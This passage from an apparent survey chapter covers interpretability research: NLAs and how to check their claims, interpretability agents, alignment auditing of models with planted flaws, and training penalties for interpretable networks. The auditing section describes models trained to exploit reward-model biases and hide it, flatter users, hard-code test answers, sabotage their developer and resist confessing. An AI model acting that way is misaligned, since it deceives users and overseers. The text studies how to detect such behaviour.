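Selecting or rewarding better descriptions has had mixed results. Dingeto sampled five descriptions of each activation and had a judge keep the most truthful, but the rate of false claims fell only from 74.7% to 68.8%. Rewarding the verbalizer for claims that affected the reconstruction taught it to restructure its sentences, and the audit showed no improvement. Bazzani and Mossing's late reward for true claims worked better, but it needs a judge to check the claims against the text. Dingeto's own remedy changes how the subject model is trained, so only that model's developer can use it.

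Lek and colleagues changed the reconstruction task instead. They point out that the usual loss gives no credit for some true information. Suppose that an activation is equally likely to point right, left, up or down, and that a description correctly narrows this to "horizontal". The reconstructor has to make a single guess of length one, and the lowest average loss it can achieve is

2 − 2‖μ‖,

where μ is the mean of the remaining possibilities. Right and left cancel out, so μ is zero. It was also zero before the description ruled out up and down. The loss is 2 in both cases, and the verbalizer gets no reward for a correct and useful statement.

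In Flow-NLA, the reconstructor receives the description and a copy of the activation mixed with random noise, and has to separate the activation from the noise. If the noisy copy lies between right and up, the description "horizontal" indicates that the original activation pointed right. The verbalizer's reward adds up how well the reconstructor does at many noise levels, so the description "horizontal" now increases the reward.

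The table gives the percentage of claims that the text contradicted or did not support. The middle column is for NLAs that the researchers themselves trained with the usual loss.

| Subject model | Anthropic's released NLA | Usual loss | Flow-NLA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 92.6 | 83.7 | 71.9 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 83.1 | 77.8 | 60.8 |
| Apertus 8B | none | 81.3 | 72.8 |

Flow-NLA's descriptions also had 36% to 50% fewer writing defects, such as contradictions and unfinished sentences. They were about as useful for classifying the text. For predicting whether the model would answer, refuse or ask for clarification, they were slightly better on Gemma but two to four points worse on the other models.

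This is a real improvement, although most of the claims still fail the check. Much of the benefit comes from preventing the rise in false claims that the usual training causes, so the rate stays close to its level after the warm start. The theory explains why some true statements earned no reward before, but not why false ones should become rarer. Lek and colleagues acknowledge that the new reward can still favour unsupported wording. They also relied on automated judges, and caution that other differences between the runs make it hard to attribute the improvement to the new loss alone.

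### What anyone can check

Denamganaï distinguishes between claims about the input text, claims about the activation and claims about the model's processing, such as what it plans or intends. Each kind of claim needs different evidence.

| Subject of the claim | Example | How to check it |
|---|---|---|
| The text | The user is asking about trademarks. | Read the transcript. |
| The activation | This activation represents trademark law. | Train a probe, or look for a matching SAE feature. |
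| The model's reasoning | The model is softening its answer to avoid upsetting the user. | Change the activation and see whether the behaviour changes as the claim implies. |

A claim can be true of the text but false of the activation, because an activation doesn't keep everything the model has read. The verbalizer may have guessed correctly about the text. Changing a claim and rescoring the description shows only what the reconstructor depends on, so it doesn't settle whether the claim is true of the activation.

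Nearly all the error rates above are for claims about the text, but auditors mostly want to know about the model's reasoning. The standard advice is to treat descriptions as hypotheses and confirm them by other means. Šekrst and Geld object that this works best where it is least needed. Researchers can confirm an account of a rhyme or an arithmetic error, but they have no independent record of a production model's hidden objective to check a description against. An intervention can still test a claim that predicts a particular change in behaviour, but many claims about beliefs or motives predict no such change.

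Šekrst and Geld recommend publishing the rate of false claims about the text and treating it as the minimum rate of false claims about reasoning. That rate is a sensible starting estimate, but nobody has shown that claims about reasoning are false at least as often.

### A checking procedure, from cheapest to most expensive

In one good example, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues gave Opus 4.6 a rhyming couplet and ran the most informative check themselves. At the line break after the first line, the NLA described a humorous verse about an animal, a header reading "Foolish poetry!", and a likely ending such as "He was a hungry rabbit".

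1. **Compare the description with the transcript.** The prompt has no such header, so the auditor can cross that claim out. The claim about humorous verse is reasonable, but nobody needs an NLA to see it. "Rabbit" does not appear in the prompt, so the transcript can't confirm it. The auditor should also ask a model without access to the activation to guess the ending. With a carrot and "grab it" in the first line, it may well guess "rabbit", in which case the NLA's correct answer is weak evidence that it read a plan.

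2. **Generate more samples.** Opus 4.6 did end the line with "rabbit", so the prediction was right. The auditor can then describe the same activation several times, along with its neighbours. Ten descriptions require only about 5,000 tokens. A claim that keeps returning deserves more trust. If "rabbit" is missing before the line break, that counts for little, because the model may not form the plan until then.

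3. **Remove the claim and rescore the description.** The auditor replaces "rabbit" with a neutral filler and checks whether the reconstruction gets worse. Dingeto found that this agrees almost perfectly with changing the claim, and no model has to write the edit. The auditor should replace every mention, because any that remain can still tell the reconstructor about the rabbit. Masking the same number of unrelated words provides a comparison. If the score doesn't fall, the claim may still be true, but the reconstruction provides no evidence for it.

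4. **Steer with the edit.** Šekrst and Geld recommend this for claims about what an activation does. Here, steering with the edit from rabbit to mouse worked about half the time. This is much better evidence of a plan than the description alone, because it shows that changing the activation at the line break can change the rhyme. An auditor should compare the result with a random vector of the same size and with a vector made by editing the false header.

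5. **Train a probe.** This is worthwhile if the same question will come up often. The auditor would collect many couplets with known endings and train a probe to predict the rhyme from the activation at the line break. In Dingeto's synthetic stories, a check that used only confident probe readings caught just 27 of 733 false claims, but all 27 really were false. A confident contradiction is therefore strong evidence against a claim, while the absence of one means little.

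6. **Train a second reconstructor.** It must learn from descriptions that the NLA's own verbalizer did not write. The auditor then repeats step 3 with it. If removing "rabbit" hurts only the original reconstructor, the word may have a private meaning. Few auditors will do this for one description, but it makes sense before relying on an NLA for a whole series of audits.

An auditor who stopped after the fourth step could record that the humorous verse is consistent with the text and that steering supported the planned rhyme in about half of the attempts. Šekrst and Geld suggest using a separate field for claims about what an activation does and marking each claim as a hypothesis until it passes an intervention test.

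## Giving agents interpretability tools and experiments to run

The methods described so far follow steps that a researcher fixed in advance, whereas an agent decides what to try next after each result. The agent is a language model that can call tools, such as a function that runs a prompt through the subject model and returns a feature's activation. It can follow up an odd result, as a person would, but its work is harder to check because two runs on the same question may involve different experiments.

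### One loop, from first guess to revised description

*Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents* (Marin-Llobet and Ferrando, 2026) describes a system called InterpAgent. In one example, InterpAgent investigates an SAE feature whose one-shot description was "Knowledge and understanding expressions about technology and troubleshooting".

The agent tests this description by writing 12 prompts that should activate the feature if the description is right and 12 similar prompts that should not, then running them all through the subject model. For example, it might write the same complaint about a broken printer in English and in casual French. If only the French version activates the feature, the description is incomplete.

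The agent then scores the hypothesis on seven measures, including detection and fuzzing, and uses the weakest ones to decide what to change. A poor detection score suggests that the hypothesis is too broad, and a poor fuzzing score suggests that it relies on the wrong words. The agent writes revised hypotheses, tests them and repeats the process. It stops after a set number of rounds, or earlier if the best hypothesis stays the same and new prompts reveal no more counterexamples.

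The winning description for this feature was "Informal French syntax and colloquial expressions in tech troubleshooting contexts". Its average rank across the seven measures was 1.92 out of five candidates, while the original description came last at 4.07. All four revisions added French but kept the reference to technology. Testing the feature on casual French about cooking would show whether that reference belongs in the description.

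Sometimes the loop ends with more than one explanation. For another feature, "Coding snippets and equations" and "Terms related to medical research and methodologies" scored almost equally well, so the agent reported both and marked the feature as polysemantic.

### From automatic search to agents

In 2023, Conmy and colleagues introduced automated circuit discovery (ACDC), an early method for automating experiments without a language model to run them. To find the circuit behind a behaviour, ACDC works backwards from the network's output, cutting one connection between components at a time and measuring how much the output changes. If the change is below a threshold, ACDC leaves the connection out. In one test, GPT-2 small had to complete a range of years with a later year than the first. ACDC kept 68 of about 32,000 connections, all of which earlier researchers had found by hand. ACDC identifies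 which connections matter for a task, but a person still has to work out what they do.

FIND, a benchmark from the same year, tested whether language models could do that kind of explaining. The researchers built the benchmark's functions, so they knew the right answers. An agent chooses inputs, observes the outputs and describes the function without seeing its code. Language models often described the overall behaviour correctly but missed local exceptions. For example, if a function doubles every number except those between 10 and 20, an agent that tries only 1, 5 and 100 will miss the exception.

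In 2024, Rott Shaham and colleagues applied the same approach to real networks with MAIA, an agent for vision models. MAIA generates and edits images to find out what a neuron responds to. If a neuron activates on photographs of dogs on grass, the agent can remove the dog or replace the grass with snow and check the activation again. Its descriptions were comparable to those of human experts.

### Agents for features and circuits

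Someone studying a language model often doesn't know which feature to examine, so InterpAgent has a second component that looks for features related to a topic such as Spanish. It runs prompts about the topic and other prompts through the subject model, then uses a statistical test to find features that are more active on the first group. With thousands of features, some will pass by chance, so the system corrects for the number of tests and requires a large difference. A language model then screens the candidates and keeps between 0.2% and 4%. The surviving features were significantly more active on new prompts from their category than on random text, for five language families as well as for code, mathematics and harmful content. Someone still has to label the groups of prompts.

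Marin-Llobet and Ferrando also tested whether the revision loop improves descriptions. For each feature, they compared a one-shot description with up to four revisions by the same language model. One of the revisions ranked first for 64% of features with GPT-4o mini, 79% with Gemini 2.5 Pro and 83% with Claude 4 Sonnet.

These figures are much weaker evidence than they appear. If there are four revisions, and each is as likely to rank first as the original description, a revision will rank first 80% of the time. Gemini and Claude are close to that figure, and GPT-4o mini is well below it. The revisions resemble one another, so 80% is only a rough benchmark, but the results do not establish that revision helps on average. A fairer test would compare the agent's final choice with the original description on prompts not used in the revision.

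In *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents*, Haklay, Prakash and colleagues (2026) built an agent based on Claude Opus 4.1 to analyse circuits. They gave it the components of six circuits that earlier researchers had studied and asked it to explain what each component did. The agent had three main tools. One showed which tokens an attention head attends to. Another, the logit lens, converted a middle-layer activation into next-token probabilities. The third replaced a component's output with its output on a different prompt, to test whether the component affects the answer.

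One circuit completes sentences in which one of two named people gives something to the other. For example, if Mary and John are at a store and John hands over a drink, the model has to name Mary as the recipient. To test whether a component depended on the idea of giving, the agent tried the prompt "Sarah and Michael went to the park. Sarah talked to". It also replaced the people with a company and a client. On average, the agent made 14.2 tool calls per component over 4.5 rounds.

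A second language model, GPT-5, then matched the agent's explanations to the published ones. The agent did fairly well, though it rarely reproduced the human analysis completely. But Claude did about as well when the researchers gave it a fixed set of results and asked for an explanation in one pass. The extra experiments may have made the agent's explanations more general, but under this test that could not have raised its score.

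### Auditing a model with a planted flaw

Auditing is a more practical test of an agent. Researchers train a flaw into a model, and the agent has to find it without being told what it is.

The best-known example comes from Marks and colleagues (2025), who trained a model with a hidden objective. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues describe a version based on Claude Haiku 3.5. The model first learned from documents about an invented Oxford study. The study listed 52 biases supposedly shared by all reward models (the models that score responses during training), such as a preference for recipes that contain chocolate. Further training taught the model to act on 47 of the biases and to conceal that it was doing so. The auditor has to find odd behaviors, such as the chocolate recipes, and also discover what connects them, which is that the model knows about these biases and exploits them.

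Three of four human teams had solved the original version of this auditing task. Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* gave the task to an agent that could chat with the model, search data and use interpretability tools. A single agent succeeded 13% of the time under realistic conditions, often because it settled on an early hypothesis and kept pursuing it. Running many agents in parallel and combining their findings raised the success rate to 42%. The researchers had used this task to develop the agent, so the agent might do worse on an unfamiliar flaw.

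The same project included two other agents. One builds tests for a specified behaviour, and its tests distinguished models with the behaviour from those without it in 88% of runs. The other holds hundreds of conversations with a model to look for anything concerning. It found seven of ten planted behaviours, but a person had to review the many transcripts it flagged.

### What the NLA added

In the 2025 work, SAEs helped the agent only if they were trained on the same data as the flawed model, including the documents about the invented study. The SAE may therefore have done little more than help the agent search that data. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues instead trained an SAE and an NLA on generic text. But both halves of the NLA started as copies of the flawed model, so they could have retained information about the study.

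The auditing agent was Claude Sonnet 4.6. Anthropic reports that the agent, without access to the flawed model's training data, succeeded 12% to 15% of the time with the NLA and less than 3% without it, even with other interpretability tools. In a typical success, the agent got the model to add chocolate to a recipe and then used the NLA on the response. The NLA described the behaviour as an example of "known reward model biases". The SAE had a feature for chocolate in recipes, but none for the idea that connected the biases.

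The NLA also helped when the agent could search all the training data, but not when it could search only the early training data, which contained the invented documents. In that case, searching for "reward model" found the documents almost immediately, and the NLA was mostly a distraction. The NLA also did not help the agent find many more of the individual biases.

Two choices may have made the task easier than a real audit. The researchers used a layer where earlier work had already located a feature for reward-model bias, and the output of an NLA trained on a later layer did not mention reward models. An auditor investigating an unknown flaw would not know which layer to choose. The researchers also changed the grading rules to give credit for evidence from the model's internals, because the earlier rules had undervalued it. This change is reasonable, but it and the use of a different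 agent make the success rates hard to compare with those from 2025.

### AuditBench

Testing tools on a single flawed model can't show which ones work in general. For *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) trained 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours. These include flattering every user, slightly favouring Russia's geopolitical interests, and passing impossible coding tests by writing the expected answers into the program.

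The researchers taught each behaviour in two ways, either with example conversations or with documents describing a model that behaves that way. They then used two methods to train the models not to confess. One showed the models only good answers to questions that had previously produced confessions. The other, KTO, also penalised the confessions.

The auditing agent, Claude Haiku 4.5, could always chat with the model, and in most conditions it also had one other tool. After writing 25,000 tokens, it listed ten guesses, and it succeeded if any of them was right. The table gives some of the results, averaged over all the models with 16 runs for each.

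| Extra tool | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Having the model continue plain text, with a helper model writing many openings | 58.0% |
| Having the model write the user's next message, with a helper model | 53.2% |
| Choosing the first words of the model's reply, with a helper model | 51.6% |
| Any of these three without a helper model | 34.5–35.0% |
| Steering the model towards honesty | 22.3% |

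The three best tools use only the model's text. The five that use its internals raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on models that had learned from documents and had the weaker training against confession. On models with the stronger training, they lowered it by 3.5 to 3.8 percentage points. On the hardest models, which had learned from conversations and had the KTO training, no tool improved on ordinary chat by more than 2.1 points.

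A tool can reveal the right information without helping the agent. Sheshadri and colleagues found that in two-thirds of the runs that offered plain-text continuation, agents never used it, which helps explain why the helper model made such a difference. Honesty steering often led models to admit to faults they did not have, and the agents then wasted time investigating them. For the model that cheated on coding tests, an SAE found a good clue, features about the input and output formats of programming problems, but the agents responded by asking general questions about puzzles.

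In one favourable example, the hidden behaviour was scepticism towards AI regulation. The agent found it in 1 of 16 runs with chat alone, 8 with an SAE and 14 with an activation oracle. Two of the text-based tools with a helper model reached 15 each. However, the researchers had used this model and 11 others to develop their tools, so the results may be better than they would be on a new model.

All the models in AuditBench have a hidden behaviour, so it can't be used to test whether an agent raises false alarms about harmless models. *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026) tests three models trained to sabotage Anthropic and two harmless ones. A person working with an auditing agent identified all three saboteurs and flagged neither of the harmless models. The test was small, and the saboteurs had not been trained in concealment.

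### How an evaluation can mislead

**The agent may already know the answer.** When Haklay and colleagues asked Claude Opus 4.1 about the circuit for the Mary and John sentences, it listed individual components and their roles from memory. This prior knowledge was easy to miss because Claude had not mentioned recognising the task during the experiment, and most of its explanations used different terms from the published ones. GPT-5, the judge, also remembered parts of the circuit. For another circuit, Claude guessed a plausible mechanism without showing any sign of knowing the published one.

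The simplest control is to ask the agent about the task before it has any tools. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues chose Sonnet 4.6 as their auditor because it did not know about the published auditing game. A further control is to scramble the tool results. Haklay and colleagues replaced each result with

(1 − α) × original result + α × scrambled result.

At α = 0 the agent gets the real result, and at α = 1 it gets only the scrambled one. Accuracy fell sharply once α exceeded 0.7, so the agent was not relying on memory alone. Accuracy changed little at lower values, perhaps because the agent could still make out the original pattern or because it remembered the answer. Accuracy at α = 1 is a useful estimate of how well the agent can do by memory and guessing alone.

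**The published answer may be wrong or incomplete.** Earlier researchers had described one attention head in Pythia-160M as attending to the previous token, but the agent's experiments did not consistently support this. When Haklay and colleagues checked the head on 150 ordinary texts, the previous token received the most attention only 42% of the time. An agent that repeated the published description would have scored better than one that reported what it found.

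One control is to run the same experiments on the human explanation as on the agent's. Haklay and colleagues also propose a score that needs no human explanation. If two attention heads do the same job, exchanging their weights should barely change the model's output. The researchers separately swap the weights that determine where a head attends and those that determine what it copies. The distance between two heads is

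d = ½(√J₁ + √J₂),

where J₁ and J₂ measure how much each swap changes the model's next-token probabilities. They then check whether heads that the agent grouped together are close to one another. For each head, let a be its average distance from the others in its group and b its average distance from the nearest other group. Its score is

(b − a) / max(a, b).

If a is 0.2 and b is 0.5, the score is 0.6. A negative score means the head is closer to another group than to its own.

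Across five circuits, average scores ranged from 0.02 to 0.21 for the published groupings, from −0.13 to 0.07 for the agent's, and from −0.28 to −0.18 for random ones. The agent therefore found some real structure, though usually less than the human researchers. But an agent could group heads correctly and still describe their function wrongly, so the descriptions need separate tests.

**The agent may not need the tools.** An agent's success with an interpretability tool doesn't show that the tool helped. The control is to run the same agent with the same budget without the tool, as AuditBench does. The comparison should also include the best text-based methods, since an SAE or activation oracle may improve on ordinary chat but still be a worse choice than a helper model that writes prompts. For an agent that designs its own experiments, another useful comparison is to give the same language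 model a fixed set of results, which was enough to match the agent on circuits.

### What a human reviewer should receive

The circuit agent's final output is a short description with a summary of the main evidence. A reviewer needs more than this, because a summary can leave out the experiments that went badly. InterpAgent keeps a fuller record, with the test prompts, activations and scores for each hypothesis.

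A reviewer should be able to see which hypotheses the agent rejected and which result ruled out each one. For the French feature, this would include the original description and the prompts on which it failed. If no prompt used casual French on another subject, the reviewer could see that the agent had never tested whether the subject had to be technology.

The record should also list every experiment, including failed and uninformative ones, with the exact prompts, layers, components and steering strengths. It should keep the raw results separate from the agent's interpretation. This would help a reviewer catch an agent that treats a false confession under honesty steering as evidence of a real fault.

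Finally, the reviewer needs the code, random seeds and exact versions of the subject model and tools, so that someone else can repeat the decisive experiment without the agent. Repeating the whole investigation is a different check, since the agent may choose other experiments the second time. The report should therefore give the number of runs and how many reached the same conclusion. If each run has a 13% chance of finding the flaw and the runs are independent, there is about a 75% chance that at least one of ten will find it, but on average nearly nine of the ten reports will be wrong. Without the full record, a reviewer would have little basis for choosing among the reports.

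## Training a network towards a specified kind of explanation

An agent with good tools still has to explain whatever network training happened to produce. Someone who controls the training can instead push it towards networks that suit the explanation they want, by adding a penalty to the loss:

total loss = task loss + λ × interpretability penalty.

The task loss measures how badly the network does its job, and the weight λ sets how much the penalty matters.

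### From a preference to a penalty

Someone who wants to train a network towards a particular kind of explanation must replace that preference with a penalty that a computer can calculate from the network, usually thousands of times. The penalty should also change smoothly with the network's weights, so that the training algorithm can calculate which small adjustments would reduce it.

| Preference | What the penalty measures |
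|---|---|
| The network should ignore the background. | How much the output changes when background pixels change |
| I want to follow each decision by hand. | The number of yes-or-no questions in a decision tree that imitates the network |
| The explanation should predict what happens if I change an input. | The error of a simple formula fitted to the network's behaviour around each input |
| I want to be able to read this fact from layer 6. | The error of a small classifier that reads the fact from layer 6 |

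Suppose training could reach either of two networks. Network A has a task loss of 0.20 and a penalty of 0.50, while network B has a task loss of 0.25 and a penalty of 0.10. If the penalty is weighted by λ, their total losses are 0.20 + 0.50λ and 0.25 + 0.10λ, which are equal when λ is 0.125. Below that value training favours A, and above it training favours B, which does the task slightly worse. If λ is very large, the lowest total may come from a useless network that gives the same output for every input, because such a network is easy to explain.

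A penalty does not always reduce accuracy. If many networks can do a task about equally well, the penalty can select among them. It can even improve accuracy on new data if the person's preference reflects knowledge that the training data lack. However, a penalty only discourages what the person dislikes, whereas a constraint built into the architecture can rule it out.

### Ignoring inputs that an expert marks as irrelevant

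Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez (2017), in *Right for the Right Reasons*, let an expert mark inputs that a network should not rely on. For one training example, their penalty is

Σ (aᵢ gᵢ)²,

where aᵢ is 1 if the expert marked input i and 0 otherwise. The gradient gᵢ is the rate at which the network's output, measured as the sum of the log probabilities of all the classes, changes with input i. If three pixels have gradients of 0.5, −2 and 0.1 and the expert marked only the middle one, the penalty is 4. Training can reduce it by making the network less sensitive to that pixel. The researchers decided against rewarding large gradients on relevant inputs, because nobody knows in advance how large those should be.

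The researchers tested the method on images of handwritten digits, adding a small grey square to a random corner of each image. In the training images, the shade of the square indicated the digit, but in the test images it was random. An ordinary network classified 99.6% of the training images correctly but only 55% of the test images. When the researchers marked the squares as irrelevant, test accuracy rose to about 96%, the same as for a network trained on digits without squares.

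The penalty helped because the expert knew something that couldn't be learned from the training data. This also makes λ hard to choose. The usual method is to try several values and keep the one with the best accuracy on held-out data. But if the held-out images contain the same telltale squares, this method will favour a network that relies on them. Ross and his co-authors recommend raising λ until the penalty term is about as large as the task loss. Being wrong by a factor of ten made little difference, but with λ far too high the network did no better than guessing.

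The expert needs to mark only some of the examples. On small coloured images that either of two rules could classify, marking about 5% of the examples was enough to switch the network from one rule to the other. When the researchers included marked examples in every training batch, 50 in total (about 0.2%) were enough.

When nobody knows which inputs are misleading, Ross and colleagues suggest training one network, then training another with a penalty for relying on the inputs the first one relied on most, and repeating the process. An expert can then choose among networks that reach similar accuracy for different reasons. On the digits, the first repeat restored normal test accuracy, although some later networks went back to using the squares. The method works best when each input means something by itself. An expert would struggle, for example, to say which of the numbers that represent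 a word are irrelevant.

### Favouring networks that a small decision tree can imitate

A person can know that a network ignores the grey squares without knowing how it reaches its decisions. In *Beyond Sparsity*, Wu, Hughes and colleagues (2017) wanted people to be able to work through a prediction by hand, which Lipton calls simulatability, so they favoured networks that a small decision tree can imitate. A decision tree is a branching set of yes-or-no questions, such as whether a patient's breathing rate is above 20, in which each series of answers leads to a prediction.

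To calculate the penalty, the researchers train a tree to reproduce the network's predictions and measure the average number of questions needed to reach a prediction. If 70% of patients need two questions and 30% need five, the penalty is 2.9. They preferred this to the total size of the tree, which would heavily penalize a long branch that few patients follow.

The average number of questions does not change smoothly with the network's weights, because a tiny adjustment can leave the tree unchanged or replace one of its questions. Wu and colleagues therefore trained a small second network to estimate the number from the first network's weights, and used the estimate as the penalty. Training could lower the estimate without lowering the true number, so the estimate should be compared with real trees. They report that it followed the true values as training progressed.

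They tested the method on recurrent networks. On synthetic data, networks with the tree penalty reached an AUC of nearly 0.9 when the tree used ten questions on average. Networks with ordinary penalties on large weights needed more than 25 to do as well. On records of 11,786 intensive-care patients with sepsis, the tree penalty improved AUC by 0.05 to 0.1 for trees that used two to ten questions. It also usually gave better predictions than a decision tree of similar size trained directly on the data.

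Predicting the need for mechanical ventilation with an AUC of 0.88 still required a tree with an average of 60 questions per prediction. The researchers reduced this to 28 by starting from a simpler model, which sorts each hour of a patient's record into one of a few states, and training the network only to correct that model's predictions. They consider up to 25 questions manageable by hand, but that seems like too many for a busy doctor.

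A sepsis specialist found the ventilation tree sensible because its questions were all about breathing. The tree for deaths in hospital was stranger. It assigned a high risk to some young patients without organ failure and a low risk to some with organ failure, which led to hypotheses about variables missing from the data.

The strange rules may also have come from the tree rather than the network, since the two did not always agree. Across 12 prediction tasks, the trees matched the networks on 81% to 93% of test cases. The lowest figure was for predicting deaths in hospital, using a smaller version of the network. *Optimizing for Interpretability in Deep Neural Networks with Tree Regularization* (Wu and Parbhoo, 2019) later addressed cases where one small tree fits badly. It let people divide the inputs into meaningful groups in advance and encouraged the network to resemble a separate small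 tree in each group.

### Making local explanations accurate

A network that suits one form of explanation may suit another badly. For example, a linear explanation gives each input a weight, which estimates how much the prediction would change if that input rose by one. This describes a decision tree poorly, because a tree's prediction jumps when an input crosses a threshold.

Plumb, Perer and colleagues (2019), in *Regularizing Black-box Models for Improved Interpretability*, introduced ExpO, which trains networks so that linear explanations are accurate. For each training example, ExpO samples m similar inputs xⱼ, runs the network f on them and fits a linear formula g to the results. The penalty is the average squared error,

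(1/m) Σ (f(xⱼ) − g(xⱼ))².

Suppose a network with one input computes x², and the samples are 0.5, 1 and 1.5. The best-fitting straight line is 2x − 0.83, and the penalty is about 0.014. A network that computes 200x has no penalty, although its output changes much faster, because the penalty discourages only curvature.

On seven regression datasets, ExpO reduced the error of linear explanations by at least about 25%, and often by more than half. Predictions were more accurate on three of the datasets and about as accurate on the others. The explanations also became more stable, meaning similar inputs got more similar explanations, even though the penalty in these experiments did not measure stability directly. A separate version of ExpO, tested on images, targets stability.

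The main practical limit on ExpO is the number of inputs. For an example with d inputs, it needs at least d samples, and its computation grows with d³. A faster version varies one randomly chosen input at a time, but it improved the explanations less on average.

Plumb and colleagues then tested whether people could use the explanations. Each participant tried to raise a network's predicted house price to a target by changing one input at a time, with the explanation as a guide. The inputs had no names, so general knowledge about houses did not help. The researchers excluded six people who seemed to have clicked at random, leaving 54. These participants needed an average of 8.00 changes with the ExpO network and 11.45 with an ordinary one. Twenty-eight said ExpO's explanations were more useful, 11 chose the ordinary network's and 15 had no preference.

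This is much better evidence than the fidelity scores, because training did not optimise the number of changes, but it covers only one simple task. Some people who preferred the ordinary network liked that they could reach the target quickly with it. Plumb and colleagues think these people benefited from inaccurate explanations, because an unexpected jump in the price could land on the target by luck.

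### Measuring interpretability with people

Counting questions and measuring the error of a linear formula are guesses about what people find easy. Lage, Ross and colleagues (2018), in *Human-in-the-Loop Interpretability Prior*, measured it directly. They looked for the model M that maximises

p(X | M) × p(M),

where p(X | M) is high if the model fits the data X and p(M) is high if people find the model easy to use. Maximising this product is the same as minimising −log p(X | M) − log p(M), which is a task loss plus a penalty. Here the penalty comes from a user study.

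Nobody can run a user study at every step of training, so Lage and colleagues found accurate models first and measured interpretability afterwards. They trained 500 decision trees on each of three datasets and 250 neural networks on a fourth, varying the settings at random, and kept the models that passed an accuracy threshold. The threshold limits how much accuracy can be lost by choosing a more interpretable model. On census data, for example, the best trees were right about 83% of the time and the threshold was 80%, so choosing a tree that was easier to understand could lower accuracy by about three percentage points at most.

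They then searched among the accurate models with as few user studies as possible. In each study, people received a model and some inputs and had to work out what the model would predict. Models that people could follow faster got higher scores. A statistical procedure used the results to estimate response times for similar models that nobody had tested, along with the uncertainty of each estimate. The next model to test was the one with the lowest value of

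estimated time − uncertainty.

Suppose one untested model has an estimate of 20 seconds with an uncertainty of 2, and another has an estimate of 22 with an uncertainty of 6. Subtracting the uncertainty from each estimate gives 18 and 16, so the researchers would test the second model next because it might turn out to be much faster, despite its higher estimate.

The participants were graduate students and postdocs in machine learning. Seven worked with models that predict income from census data, and nine with models that predict whether a mushroom is poisonous. Each group tested ten models chosen by the search, answering eight questions about each. Response times fell as the search went on. Practice probably explains little of this, since one person who took the same quiz ten times became only about two seconds faster.

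The researchers also tracked four standard proxies for interpretability, which the search did not use. The search selected a tree with the fewest nodes and the shortest paths for the mushroom data, and a tree with the fewest features for the census data. Choosing one of these proxies in advance might therefore have produced a good model for one dataset and a worse one for the other.

With so few participants, the differences in response time were not statistically significant. Participants also saw only decision trees; the neural networks were used only in simulations, where one proxy stood in for human judgement. The simulations give clearer evidence that the choice of proxy matters. The best model by one proxy sometimes ranked very low by another, and calculating the right proxy on a few inputs picked better models than calculating the wrong one on 1,000.

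Such measurements can be hard to make. In an earlier pilot on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small paid tasks, average response times for two models were 31.6 and 30.9 seconds. The standard errors were two to three seconds, so 57 participants were too few to show which model was easier. A full search would have cost around $1,000. Results varied less when the same people tested every model, and Lage and colleagues recommend recruiting people who will use the model.

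### RECAP: keeping chosen content readable

These methods were designed for networks that make one kind of prediction. Dingeto, whose audit found that NLA reconstructions seldom depend on specific claims, applied a penalised loss to language models. The method, called RECAP, attaches small linear classifiers to one of the model's layers. Dingeto calls these classifiers heads, but they are unrelated to attention heads. The user chooses some content, such as whether a particular word appeared recently, and each head tries to predict it from the activation. The loss is

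L(θ) + w H(h, y).

L is the ordinary next-token prediction loss, and θ is the model's weights. H measures the heads' errors in predicting the correct answers y from the activation h, and w sets the strength of the penalty. Unlike an ordinary probe, which leaves the subject model unchanged, RECAP changes the model's weights so that the heads can predict the answers more accurately.

Dingeto first tested RECAP on small models trained on stories and market scenes made from templates. After training, Dingeto set the heads aside and fitted new probes, which read the chosen content perfectly in all five runs. Next-token prediction loss rose by only 0.001 nats, meaning the model gave the correct token about 0.1% less probability on average.

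The improvement carried over to NLAs in this setting. In one run, an NLA for an ordinary model made 1,200 claims about the name, place and object in a story, and 733 were false, while none of the claims about these details from the RECAP model's NLA were false. With RECAP, the NLA still guessed about the activity and the ending, which the activation could not contain.

Dingeto then continued training Pythia-160M on real text. The heads predicted which of a set of common words had appeared in the last 64 tokens, and which word was eight tokens back. In the table, "cost" is the rise in next-token loss compared with a control model given the same extra training without heads. AUC measures how well new probes could read the chosen content. The balanced versions give more weight to the rare cases where a word is present.

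| Training | w | Cost in nats | Probe AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control | | | 0.77–0.80 |
| 8 words, unbalanced | 1.0 | 0.047 | 1.00 |
| 64 words, unbalanced | 1.0 | 0.064 | 0.95–0.97 |
| 64 words, balanced | 0.1 | 0.010 | 0.97–0.99 |
| 512 words, balanced | 1.0 | 0.14–0.20 | 0.97–0.99 |

The 0.010-nat increase in loss is an average over three runs, with a 95% interval from −0.015 to 0.034, so the true increase could be zero or about three times as high. The increase is substantial for 512 words, where the model gives the correct token 13% to 18% less probability on average. Some of this may be due to the higher weight rather than the number of words.

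Written descriptions improved less than the probe results. Dingeto trained NLAs on the Pythia models and checked whether the words they reported had appeared in the last 64 tokens. For the RECAP models, 44% to 46% of the reported words had, compared with 0% to 6% for the controls. A probe set to find the same share of the words was right about 80% of the time. Dingeto tried a larger reconstructor, a direct reward for true claims and other changes to the NLA, but none made it as accurate as the probe. A probe is therefore the better way to check whether a chosen word is in the activation.

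The benefit also fades if training continues without the heads. After 250 further steps, the AUC for detecting words had fallen from about 0.99 to 0.84, and after 2,000 steps it was only slightly above the control's. Applying the penalty at every tenth step kept the AUC between 0.85 and 0.90. A developer who fine-tunes a model after RECAP therefore has to keep the heads in place.

### Satisfying the penalty without becoming understandable

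The main objection to all of these methods is that training reduces the penalty in whatever way is easiest, which may not make the network any easier to understand. Dingeto's experiments include two examples of this.

In the first, Dingeto trained heads for 512 words without balancing the loss. The heads reached a low loss, but new probes could not read the words. Most words are absent from most passages, so the heads had learned to answer "absent" every time. Suppose a word appears in 1% of passages. A head that ignores the activation and always gives the word a 1% chance has an average loss of 0.056. If each passage that contains the word counts 100 times, no fixed answer can get the loss below about 1.38, so the head has to use the activation to get a lower loss. Balancing the loss in this way made all 512 words readable.

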